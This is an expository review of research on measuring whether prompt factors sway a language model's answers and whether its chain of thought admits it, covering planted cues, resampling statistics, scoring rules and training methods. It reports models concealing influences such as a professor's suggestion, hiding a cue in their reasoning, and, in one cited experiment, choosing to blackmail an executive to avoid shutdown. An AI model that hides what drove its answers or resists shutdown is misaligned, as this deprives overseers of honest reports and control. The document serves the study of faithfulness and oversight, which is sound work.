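# Labelling unacknowledged influence on a language model's answers when no cue has been planted

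## What an influence label is and what is lost when no cue is planted

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation in small fragments, drawing each one from a probability distribution. This drawing is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps read like an account of how the model arrived at its answer, and both people and monitoring software treat them as one. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. These models usually write the steps in a separate stretch of text that the user may never see, followed by a short visible answer. Developers can change such habits by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to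 imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own texts, and a score determines which kinds become more likely.

A model's account of its answer often leaves out something that changed the answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models trivia and common-misconception questions, each with a user's suggested answer attached, and asked the models to end with a line naming whatever they had relied on. Nine of the eleven named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer.

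Training a model to stop doing this requires examples for which someone already knows whether the suggestion affected the answer. An influence label is a judgement about whether a factor, meaning any feature of the prompt, influenced a given output. Here, a factor influences an output if removing or altering it, with everything else unchanged, changes how often the model gives that output. An acknowledgment is a statement, in the reasoning or the answer, that the factor had this effect. Each label applies to only one model, because a sentence that sways one model may not affect another. For this reason, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built a separate dataset for every pairing of model and question set.

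### The planted-cue recipe

The easiest way to get a label is to put the factor into the prompt oneself. For example, an experimenter gives a model a four-option multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B, and the model answers B. She then adds a planted cue, a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and runs the model again. If it still answers B, the cue did not change its answer. If it switches to A, she checks whether its reasoning includes the professor's opinion as a reason for the switch or supports A only on the merits, as though nobody had suggested it.

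Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 questions and twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered each question once without a cue and once with each of six cues. Besides the professor, these included a claim that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, and a note that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. Young counted a cue as influential only if the answer changed to the one the cue pointed to, which happened 10,276 times. In those cases, the models acknowledged the cue between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The kind of cue mattered about as much as the model. The models acknowledged the earlier conversation 35.5 percent of the time and the unauthorized access 79.4 percent of the time.

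The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed these features without ever mentioning them in the chain of thought.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue can miss the cue's influence. If the model would have chosen the cued option anyway, removing the cue changes nothing, and the comparison shows "no influence" even if the model would have followed a cue to any other option. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a better test, which uses two prompts whose cues point to different options. The model counts as sensitive if its answer follows the cue from one option to the other.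 They noticed the problem only after they had trained their models, so they used the two-cue test for evaluation, but their training labels came from the comparison with and without the cue.

### Four cases, and a score that constant answers cannot win

Influence is present or absent, and the explanation credits the factor or does not. That gives four cases.

| | Explanation credits the factor | Explanation does not credit it |
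|---|---|---|
| **Factor had influence** | correct acknowledgment | omission |
| **Factor had no influence** | false attribution | correct silence |

Cheah and colleagues illustrate the cases with a story in which Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit, the model chooses "to be helpful". They then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If the model switches to "to take credit", its explanation should mention the secrecy, and leaving it out is an omission. If the model still chooses "to be helpful", an explanation that attributes the answer to the secrecy is a false attribution.

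Young's percentages cover only the top row of the table, so a model that wrote "the professor's view decided this" under every answer would score 100 percent. Counting correct verdicts over all four cases does not help much, because it rewards a model that never mentions a cue. Young's cues changed the answer in roughly 20 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model, so such a model would be right more than half the time.

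The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which scores the two rows separately and averages them:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential factors credited + share of non-influential factors left uncredited)

Always crediting the factor gives ½ × (1 + 0), never crediting it gives ½ × (0 + 1), and crediting it at random with probability p gives ½ × (p + 1 − p). All three equal 0.50, whatever the mix of cases, so scoring higher requires distinguishing factors that influenced the answer from those that did not. A model can look candid because it credits the factor often, yet still score low. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 mini credited the user's suggestion in 71 percent of the cases where it mattered, far more than most models, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it did not, so it scores 0.53. GPT-5.5, with 55 and 23 percent, scores 0.66, the highest of the eleven models.

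Other scores also give zero to a model that always mentions the influence or never does. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, multiply the two shares and take the square root. Cheah and colleagues report the correlation between influence and mention across a dataset. Their training reward is cruder, giving one point whenever mention and influence agree. If most cases showed no influence, a model could get a high reward by never mentioning any, so they balance the data to make half the cases show influence.

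### What planting supplies

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe planted-cue settings as narrow because they have a single known input feature and a single output behaviour defined in advance. This narrowness also makes the labels easy to produce. An experimenter who plants a cue already knows which factor to test, and the program that inserted the cue can delete it and leave the rest of the prompt identical. She knows which answer the cue points to, so she can recognise a switch caused by it. Hase and Potts make switches easier to interpret by cutting every question down to two options, so any change of answer is a move towards the cue or away from it. The experimenter also knows what to look for in the explanation. Young's software searches for phrases like "professor" or "previous conversation", and Turpin and colleagues include a description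 of the cue in their judge model's instructions.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which nobody planted a cue. A model turned what should have been a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When "I love being accepted" replaced it, the story stayed a comedy.

To label that case, someone has to do four things that the planted cue had made trivial: find a candidate factor, alter it and nothing else, measure the change in the output, and judge whether an explanation names it. Finding the candidate is hard because nothing marks the phrase out from the rest of the prompt, and random edits are rarely informative. Altering it alone is hard because changing one word can have several effects. Using "love" removes the suggestion of addiction but also makes the sentence warmer, and a label based on this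 one edit cannot separate the two effects. The output is a story rather than an answer letter, so measuring the change requires defining "psychological decline" and counting how often it appears under each wording, over enough runs that sampling noise does not determine the result. If the model explained that it had explored the darker side of a need for approval, deciding whether that names the phrase would require interpretation, which a string search cannot provide.

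Methods disagree on this last task even when a cue has been planted. Young applied two procedures to the same 10,276 cases. A single judge model found acknowledgment in 69.7 percent, and a keyword search backed by a panel of three models found it in 82.6 percent. For the professor cue alone, the figures were 53.9 and 97.3 percent. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds keyword matching by itself as a third procedure and treats all three as different ways to measure one loosely defined idea. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues put the acknowledgment rate of DeepSeek-R1, one of Young's twelve models, at 39 percent, while Young found 74.8 percent. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion for what counts as acknowledgment.

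A model can mention a cue without acknowledging that the cue influenced its answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) sorts the reasoning of models that followed a cue into "relied", "discarded" and "unmentioned". If a model mentions the professor, declares the opinion irrelevant and then gives the professor's answer, its reasoning belongs under "discarded", but a keyword search would count it as acknowledging the influence.

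Whether a judge finds an omission also depends on which text the judge reads, even when the influence label is correct. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. In 55.4 percent of them, words relating to the cue appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the visible answer.

### Faithful and plausible

The four tasks take effort, but having people read the explanations and mark the good ones would measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), similarly call an explanation plausible when it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding.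 An argument for option A can be plausible even when the model chose A because of the professor. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human readers cannot detect this, because a reader who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one. To show that a useful explanation can also be unfaithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the highlighting shows which answers to trust, but every highlight would be a false claim about what the model attended to.

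Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that nobody could obtain supervision for faithfulness because annotators have no access to the truth. Influence labels partly avoid this problem by taking the supervision from experiments on the model instead of annotators' judgments about what makes a good reason. But they capture only part of what faithfulness means. As Zhou and colleagues point out, information that merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, however heavily the model's internal processing drew on it. Explanations could therefore agree with every label in a dataset and still misdescribe how the model works.

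### From label to training signal

Researchers have used labels to train models in three ways: rewriting the model's text, rewarding it, and asking the model questions about itself.

Verbalization fine-tuning, the method of Turpin and colleagues, is the main early example of rewriting. They used cases in which a planted cue had changed the answer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but its reasoning did not mention the cue. A stronger model edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue, changing as little as possible, so that it acknowledged the cue's influence and ended on the cued answer. They edited the uncued version because a cue tends to distort the reasoning written in its presence. Where the cue had changed nothing, they used the uncued reasoning unedited. Fine-tuning on two cues raised acknowledgment of five others from 8 to 43 percent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded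 the model for following cues, acknowledgment rose to 94 percent, and only 6 percent of all responses followed a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88 percent without the earlier fine-tuning.

These results mainly concern failures to mention an influential cue. Before the reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model rarely credited a cue that had not affected its answer, but its balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar cues was only 68 percent because it still missed many that had. By the end, it credited the cue almost every time, which was rarely wrong in an environment where the cue almost always mattered. The experiment also established only that the cue changed the answer, and the editor supplied the sentences about how the cue worked on the model. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing only the closing line that names what the model relied on, leaving the reasoning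 and the answer unchanged.

Training with rewards lets the model choose its own wording. Cheah and colleagues reward the model for mentioning an inserted word if it influenced the answer, and for not mentioning it otherwise. They detect mentions by matching forms of the word, which misses synonyms. Hase and Potts use a second model, called a simulator, which reads the first model's reasoning and predicts its answer to a counterfactual input, a version of the prompt with the factor changed. Reasoning counts as faithful if it leads to a correct prediction. They also have the model rewrite reasoning that fails this test, and found that combining rewriting with reinforcement learning was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

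When a model is trained on questions about influence, the label is the answer it learns to give. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ask a model how its answer would change if the cue were removed, and train it on the result of comparing its answers with and without the cue. Karvonen and colleagues ask for a yes or no about a specific edit. Both questions name the candidate factor, so a good score is no evidence that the model would mention it unasked. Cheah and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on yes-or-no questions became much better at recognising which insertions had changed their decisions, but still failed to mention them when explaining those decisions.

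Hase and Potts ran their method with and without planted cues, which gives a rough idea of how much the cues matter. Training improved the simulator's score by 35 points with planted cues, and by 2 points with related questions written by a language model. The ratio of these gains means little, because the two scores are different measures and because Hase and Potts deliberately kept related questions where the model's answer was unexpected given the simulator's predictions. The drop is still large enough that success with planted cues is weak evidence of how well the same training will work without them.

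## Resampling answers to measure influence: effect size, noise and cost

Most labels for unplanted factors rest on a comparison of two rates. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives a particular output when the factor is in the prompt. Let p₀ be the probability of the same output on the counterfactual input, where the factor is missing or changed. Then

influence = p₁ − p₀

Nobody can read these probabilities off a model that reasons at length before it answers, because countless different chains of thought lead to the same answer. Researchers estimate them by resampling: they run the model n times on each prompt and count. If the output appears k₁ times with the factor and k₀ times without it, then

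estimated influence = k₁/n − k₀/n

standard error = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Since p₁ and p₀ are unknown, we calculate it from the observed rates.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give an example from Claude Opus 4.7. Asked for a Python function that returns the largest element of a list, the model used an explicit loop in 2 of 5 answers. When the prompt also asked for three helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all 5. The estimated influence of that instruction is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of 22. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assigns no error at all to a side with 5 out of 5, and a model that wrote loops 70 percent of the time would still produce five in a row one time in six. (This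 figure and the other worked error rates and costs below are the author's own calculations, which treat runs as independent.)

Switching sampling off removes the noise but gives a poor measure of effect size. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gives one fixed answer and any change in the answer appears to come from the change in the prompt. But for a model that answers with a single letter, A or B, a phrase that raises the probability of A from 45 to 55 percent flips the greedy answer, while one that raises it from 55 to 95 percent does not. With a chain of thought, the greedy answer may not even be the most common one. Suppose a model opens its reasoning in one way 40 percent of the time and then concludes A, and in two other ways 30 percent of the time each and then concludes B. Greedy decoding returns A, though 60 percent of samples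 end in B.

Sampling each prompt only once can also make chance variation look like influence. If a model splits its answers evenly between A and B whatever the prompt contains, the answer will be B without the cue and A with it in a quarter of pairs, and each of these would be counted as a switch caused by the cue.

### How often chance looks like influence

Noise is greatest for an output that occurs half the time. Suppose the factor has no influence on such an output. With 10 runs with the factor and 10 without, the standard error of the difference in rates is 22 points, and a difference of 50 points or more in either direction occurs by chance 4.1 percent of the time. With 30 runs per condition, the standard error is 13 points, and a difference that large occurs about once in 7,400 comparisons. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and reducing it to 5 points takes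 200 runs per condition.

An investigator who does not know the cause will test many candidates, and the 4 percent error rate applies to each test. If the tests are independent, ten irrelevant edits at 10 runs per side have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false cause. In practice the tests usually share one batch of runs on the original prompt, which lowers the chance to about one in four but means that false causes tend to occur together. For example, if the output happened to appear in only 2 of the 10 original runs, each irrelevant edit has a 17 percent chance of looking like a cause.

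Automated searches for training examples run into the same problem. In the pipeline of Zeng and colleagues, a helper model proposes an edit meant to flip or preserve the target model's answer, and the pipeline samples the target model to check whether the edit worked. Failed edits are revised until one works or the search ends. This is efficient, but each revision is another chance for noise to be mistaken for a flip. Repeating the successful experiments with fresh runs helps guard against this. Karvonen and colleagues, whose pipeline uses 30 runs to measure each rate for evaluation data and 10 for training data, repeated the experiments behind their evaluation set, and about 90 percent held up. They recreated each edit from a description of its intent, so some of the failures probably came from different wording rather than noise in the first experiment.

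Small samples can also miss real influence. If a factor raises the frequency of an output from 35 to 65 percent, a test with 10 runs with the factor and 10 without will meet a 50-point threshold only a quarter of the time. Influence on rare outputs is even harder to measure. A behaviour with a base rate of 10 percent is absent from ten runs 35 percent of the time, so an edit that seems to have abolished it may have done nothing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore investigate only behaviours that occur in at least 30 percent of responses. As a result, their labels do not cover a model's occasional behaviours, which may include those a developer most wants explained.

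### Thresholds and the cases they remove

An influence label usually has to be yes or no, so it needs a threshold for how large a difference counts. For their yes-or-no questions, Zeng and colleagues count an edit as a flip if the most common answer differs between the two prompts. In the loop example, the majority went from "no loop" to "loop", so the correct label was yes, and Opus was wrong to predict no. But if the model's true rate of answering "loop" on the original prompt is 40 percent, a fresh batch of five answers would have a "loop" majority 32 percent of the time. The majority would then be the same for both prompts, and the correct label would be no.

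More runs correct that error, but they don't help when an output occurs exactly half the time under both prompts. Each majority is then equally likely to go either way, so with any odd number of runs the two disagree half the time. The rule can also miss a large influence, since an answer's frequency can rise from 55 to 95 percent without changing the majority.

Karvonen and colleagues label edits by the size of the change in the behaviour's rate. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They discard everything in between. This makes it unlikely that noise moves an edit from one label to the other, but it also discards many edits that had no effect. For an output with a base rate of 50 percent, 25 percent of irrelevant edits are discarded at 30 runs per side, and 46 percent at 10 runs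 per side.

A cheaper rule, which Zhou and colleagues apply to answers that match a suggestion, needs only four reruns without the factor. If the answer recurs at most once, the factor counts as influential. If it recurs at least three times, the factor counts as non-influential, and if it recurs exactly twice, they drop the case. For an answer the model would give half the time anyway, the chances are 5/16 influential, 5/16 non-influential and 6/16 dropped. Other rates give a clearer verdict:

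| Chance of the answer without the factor | Labelled influential | Dropped | Labelled non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 75% | 5.1% | 21.1% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 94.8% |

The middle row shows the weakness of a rule that uses only one run with the factor present. If an answer occurs half the time on both prompts, the factor has no effect on it. But when that answer appears in the one run, there is a 31 percent chance that the rule will count the factor as its cause.

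How much this matters depends on how many cases have rates near the middle. On Zhou and colleagues' trivia and misconception questions, only 1 to 6 percent of cases fell into the dropped group. To estimate how stable the remaining labels were, they drew a plausible true rate for each case given its four reruns, simulated four new reruns from that rate and applied the rule again. Between 97 and 98 percent of the labels stayed the same. As a direct check, they also sampled eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it. The suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 80 percentage points on average in cases labelled influential, and by 7 to 9 points in cases labelled non-influential.

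Dropping the middle leaves a training set made up mostly of answers the model would almost always or almost never have given alone, with few examples of a factor that tipped an undecided model. A suggestion can most easily change an answer when the model is undecided, so the missing examples resemble cases that matter in use. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on such labels, and its errors fit this account. It failed to credit an influential factor 29 percent of the time when none of the four reruns gave the suggested answer, and 46 percent of the time when one did. False attributions rose from 16 percent when all four reruns gave the answer to 40 percent when only three did. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, which are least reliable when the reruns disagree.

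Thresholds affect test scores too. A stricter rule that admits only unanimous reruns raised the balanced accuracy of the same trained models by 0.02 to 0.04. Scores from studies with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same questions.

Keeping only prompts with a stable original answer can bias the measured effect of removing text. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) measure how much the rate of an answer falls when they remove one segment of the prompt, with 10 runs on each version. They keep only prompts whose answer appeared in at least 70 percent of the original runs, so that the labels reflect the removal and not an unstable baseline. This filter removes most unstable answers, but an answer with a true rate of 50 percent still passes 17 percent of the time, and when it does, its average rate in those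 10 runs is 74 percent. If the same runs then serve as the baseline, removing a segment that has no influence appears to lower the rate by 24 points on average. Measuring the baseline on a second, separate batch of original runs would remove this bias.

### Probability targets and the Brier score

A threshold is unnecessary if the model's task is to state a probability. Suppose an output occurs with probability p, and the model states q. After one run, record y = 1 if the output occurred and y = 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)², and its average over many runs is

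p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if stating the true probability minimises its expected value. The logarithmic and spherical scores are also proper.

Noisy labels are usable because the noise doesn't change which prediction has the lowest average squared error. If the target is a rate measured from n runs, a prediction q has an average squared error of (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. Using fewer runs increases the error, but the best prediction is still p. A case where p is 50 percent can therefore stay in the training set and teach the model to predict 50 percent.

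Zeng and colleagues score numerical questions by subtracting the squared error from 1, so higher is better. In one question, Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its code for a certain task would call at least one function from a list of built-in functions. The code did so in one of five samples, so the score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48. Always predicting the average rate can score reasonably well, so Zeng and colleagues report how much a model improves on a dummy predictor that ignores the individual case.

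Using a proper scoring rule probably matters more than which one is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several of these rules as rewards and tested them on 965 held-out forecasting questions. All the trained models had a lower Brier score than the base model. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, while the log-trained model had the best log score and the smallest calibration error. The questions were not about a model's own behaviour, so the comparison is only indirectly relevant to influence labels.

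The training target should be the signed difference in how often the answer occurs with and without the edit, k₁/n − k₀/n, because its errors average out. How often the answer changes after an edit doesn't measure influence, since an answer that occurs half the time also changes on half of all plain reruns. The absolute difference is also unsuitable because its errors don't average out. With 10 runs per side and a base rate of one half, a factor with no influence shows an average absolute difference of 18 percentage points, so a model trained on absolute differences would learn to report influence everywhere.

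Probability targets also suit only some kinds of training. Levy and colleagues can use them because they train a separate model to output a number for each segment of the prompt. A prose explanation either mentions the user's suggestion as an influence or leaves it out, so anyone training a model to write such explanations has to decide whether an influence of 30 points should be mentioned.

### What the runs cost

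A prompt with m removable pieces has m + 1 versions worth running: the original and one with each piece missing. At n runs per version, the cost is

n(m + 1) generations

and testing every pair of pieces adds n·m(m − 1)/2. For a prompt of 20 sentences and 10 runs, single removals take 210 generations. Pairs, which can reveal factors that back each other up, add 1,900. Testing every combination of the 20 sentences would mean running more than a million versions of one prompt.

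Reasoning models need a lot of compute for each generation because their responses are long. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied responses that averaged 4,208 tokens, the fragments of text in which a model writes. At that length, the 210 generations come to almost 900,000 tokens for a single prompt. Levy and colleagues left out one of their three datasets when testing their second model because its reasoning was too long for their computing resources.

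Investigators can reduce the number of generations in several ways. Zhou and colleagues added one piece at a time to a question, so removing it always left the same bare question, and they could reuse four reruns of that question for every piece. Zeng and colleagues compute most labels once, using the model before training, because they assume training changes its behaviour only slightly. An investigator can also work in two stages. Testing 20 pieces with 30 runs per version takes 630 generations, including those for the original prompt. A first pass with 10 runs per version takes 210, and if two pieces look influential, 30 new runs for each and for the original prompt take another 90. The second pass would rule out most false causes from the first, but it would not find real influences that the first pass missed.

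Another option is to accept noisier labels. When Zhou and colleagues trained on labels from one rerun instead of four, balanced accuracy was 0.83 instead of 0.86, a difference within the margin of error. A model can still learn a pattern from many slightly unreliable examples, since random mistakes partly cancel. Noise is more of a problem in evaluation, where each wrong label counts against a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a model that reproduced their four-rerun labels perfectly would score only 0.95 to 0.97 against a fresh set of labels.

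Levy and colleagues try to limit resampling to a single training stage. They train a copy of the target model to read one finished response and predict, in a single pass, how much each segment of the prompt mattered. This forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same responses, and the researchers estimate that it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Training it still requires thousands of resampled examples.

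### Resampling from inside the reasoning

Rerunning whole prompts measures a factor's total influence on the answer but does not show where in the reasoning it took effect. To find where, researchers cut a chain of thought after a given sentence and let the model continue from there many times.

Bogdan and colleagues did this with ten hard mathematics questions that their model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. Many replacements merely repeated the original in other words, so they counted only those with a different meaning:

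importance of a sentence = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It suits questions with many possible answers, but it is never negative, so noise pushes estimates from small samples upwards, much as it does with absolute gaps.

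In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell over several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence, the model's reasoning switched to converting the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses this turning point because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

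The method takes far more compute than removing parts of a prompt. The responses averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each cut point mean about 14,400 continuations per response, or roughly 30 million tokens if a typical continuation is half as long as the full response. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this total by stopping once the model had converged on an answer.

When a sentence is deleted, its idea can also come back later in the reasoning, which makes the sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed away and only then measured the effect. They tested a scenario in which a model can blackmail the executive who is about to shut it down. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four resamplings, and removing them hardly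 changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. A model that explained its blackmail by pointing to the statements about survival would be citing text that had little effect on its choice. The experiment does not rule out self-preservation as a motive, since a motive could influence the choice without that sentence, and Macar and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

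They also used resampling to trace the influence of a planted cue that the reasoning never mentioned. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on each question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it, and chose 40 questions on which the suggestion made the model give the suggested answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the suggestion and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

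The share of continuations that reached the suggested answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Some rise is inevitable because the last sentences of the copied text nearly state the answer. But the gradual rise before that point is evidence that the suggestion had biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. These models often begin a correction with the word "Wait", which appeared 30 percent less often when the suggestion was present.

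A factor can therefore have a large influence on the answer even if no single sentence carries much of it. Deleting sentences one by one could make such a factor seem to have little influence, whereas removing it from the prompt would show its effect. The position of an acknowledgment is also somewhat arbitrary. A training example that inserts "the suggestion is shaping my answer here" at one point names the right factor, but the influence may not be concentrated at that point.

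Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a factor that occurs in ordinary use, the name on a job application. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names suggesting a gender and ethnicity. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each version instead of resampling one intensively. They continued each chain once from every sentence and pooled the results for sentences of similar meaning, which made the effect of each group measurable despite the single continuations. A separate regression attributed, on average, 77.5 percent of the difference between Black female and White male candidates to which kinds of sentence appeared, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified. The relation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Someone reading one such chain of thought would see an ordinary reason for rejection,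 and would have to compare hundreds to see that the name made that reason more likely to appear.

### Holding the response fixed

Much of the noise in all these experiments comes from comparing different texts. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid it by keeping the text the same. They take a response y that the model has already written and have the model process it twice, once after the original prompt x and once after the altered prompt x′. At every position t, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the difference between the prompts there is

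KL( p(next token | x′, y before t) ‖ p(next token | x, y before t) )

Neither pass generates text, so the comparison has no sampling noise for a given response. It can reveal shifts too small to notice in sampled text, such as a slightly higher probability of one adjective over another. The comparison includes only the most likely tokens under either prompt and the token that the response actually contains, which keeps the calculation manageable.

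The test case gave models personal stories and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Half the prompts also included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and a small DeepSeek model's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. The drops in accuracy probably understate how many answers changed, because the suggestion was sometimes right and corrected errors. A keyword-assisted search of 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion found explicit acknowledgment of it in 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

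Im and colleagues then looked for where inside the models the difference was carried. The wording of the question and "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, stood out. Copying the models' internal states at these positions from one condition into the other removed 16 percent of the divergence in Gemma and 19 percent in DeepSeek, far more than copying them at the same number of random positions. The rest of the divergence came from elsewhere, which again suggests that the influence is diffuse.

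Comparing two prompts on a fixed response does not replace resampling as a source of influence labels, because it doesn't measure how often each prompt leads to a given answer. Once the reasoning has reached "the author is in the wrong", both prompts make that verdict nearly certain, so the probability of the final word is almost the same under each. The suggestion may still have influenced the verdict hundreds of tokens earlier, by making that line of argument more likely.

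In principle, one could add up the small per-token differences to calculate how often the model would have written each response without the suggestion. For long responses, the totals become too large for this to work. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 4,208 tokens adds up to about 42 on a natural-log scale, which makes a typical response more than 10¹⁸ times likelier under one prompt than under the other. An estimate that weights responses by such ratios would depend almost entirely on one or two of them. The method can therefore show with little computation where a factor acts, but measuring how often it changes the answer still requires running the model again.

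## Removing identifiable pieces of the input: suggestions, passages and tool outputs

Many real prompts come in separate parts. A search assistant may receive a question, several retrieved passages, the output of a tool such as a calculator, and the user's guess at the answer. The software that assembles the prompt can identify where each part begins and ends, so investigators don't have to search the text for candidate factors. They can test whether a passage affected the answer by withholding it and running the model again.

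Zhou and colleagues turned this test into CREDIT, a method for training a model to write an accurate closing line about what its answer relied on. The line begins "RELIED ON:" and reads "none" if the answer doesn't depend on any of the supplied material.

### From reruns to a corrected line

Each piece of information in CREDIT supports one known answer. If the model gives that answer, the four-rerun rule decides whether the piece was influential. The piece counts as influential if the answer recurs in at most one of the reruns without it, and as non-influential if the answer recurs in at least three. If the model gives any other answer, the piece counts as non-influential.

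This definition counts a piece as influential only if the model adopts its answer from that piece. If a user suggests Lyon and this prompts the model to reconsider and switch from Marseille to Paris, the suggestion counts as non-influential even though it changed the answer. The reruns also leave out the request for a closing line, so two things change at once, though the request probably has little effect on a trivia answer.

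To train the model, Zhou and colleagues first have it write its reasoning, an answer and a closing line. They use the reruns to label the piece of input as influential or non-influential. A program then replaces the closing line with one that matches the label, and they fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. For an influential suggestion, the new line names the suggested answer and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". For a non-influential one, it reads "RELIED ON: none". They keep all the influential examples and at most two non-influential examples for each influential one. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this gave about 27,500 examples covering user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

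The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them. A user sees only the answer and the closing line, so they would not see an admission in the reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning can also change the behaviour the model is supposed to report. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on edited reasoning, its accuracy on questions with a correct suggestion rose from 87 to 94 percent, and different suggestions began to influence its answers.

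### Results on user suggestions

The main test used 105 trivia questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After CREDIT | Omissions after | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

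Before training, Qwen3-8B omitted every influential suggestion. Qwen3-14B's gain is borderline on so few questions, but its score rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on 500 new ones. On the larger question set used to test the commercial models, the four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-5.5, the best of the untrained commercial models, scored 0.66.

Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B. An instruction to name only information that had changed the answer raised the score to just 0.51. In the shuffled-label control, each training response received the closing line of a random other example, which kept the format but made the labels meaningless. This control scored 0.50, which is good evidence that CREDIT's gain came from the labels. A reinforcement-learning variant scored 0.51, but it left out parts of the method it was based on.

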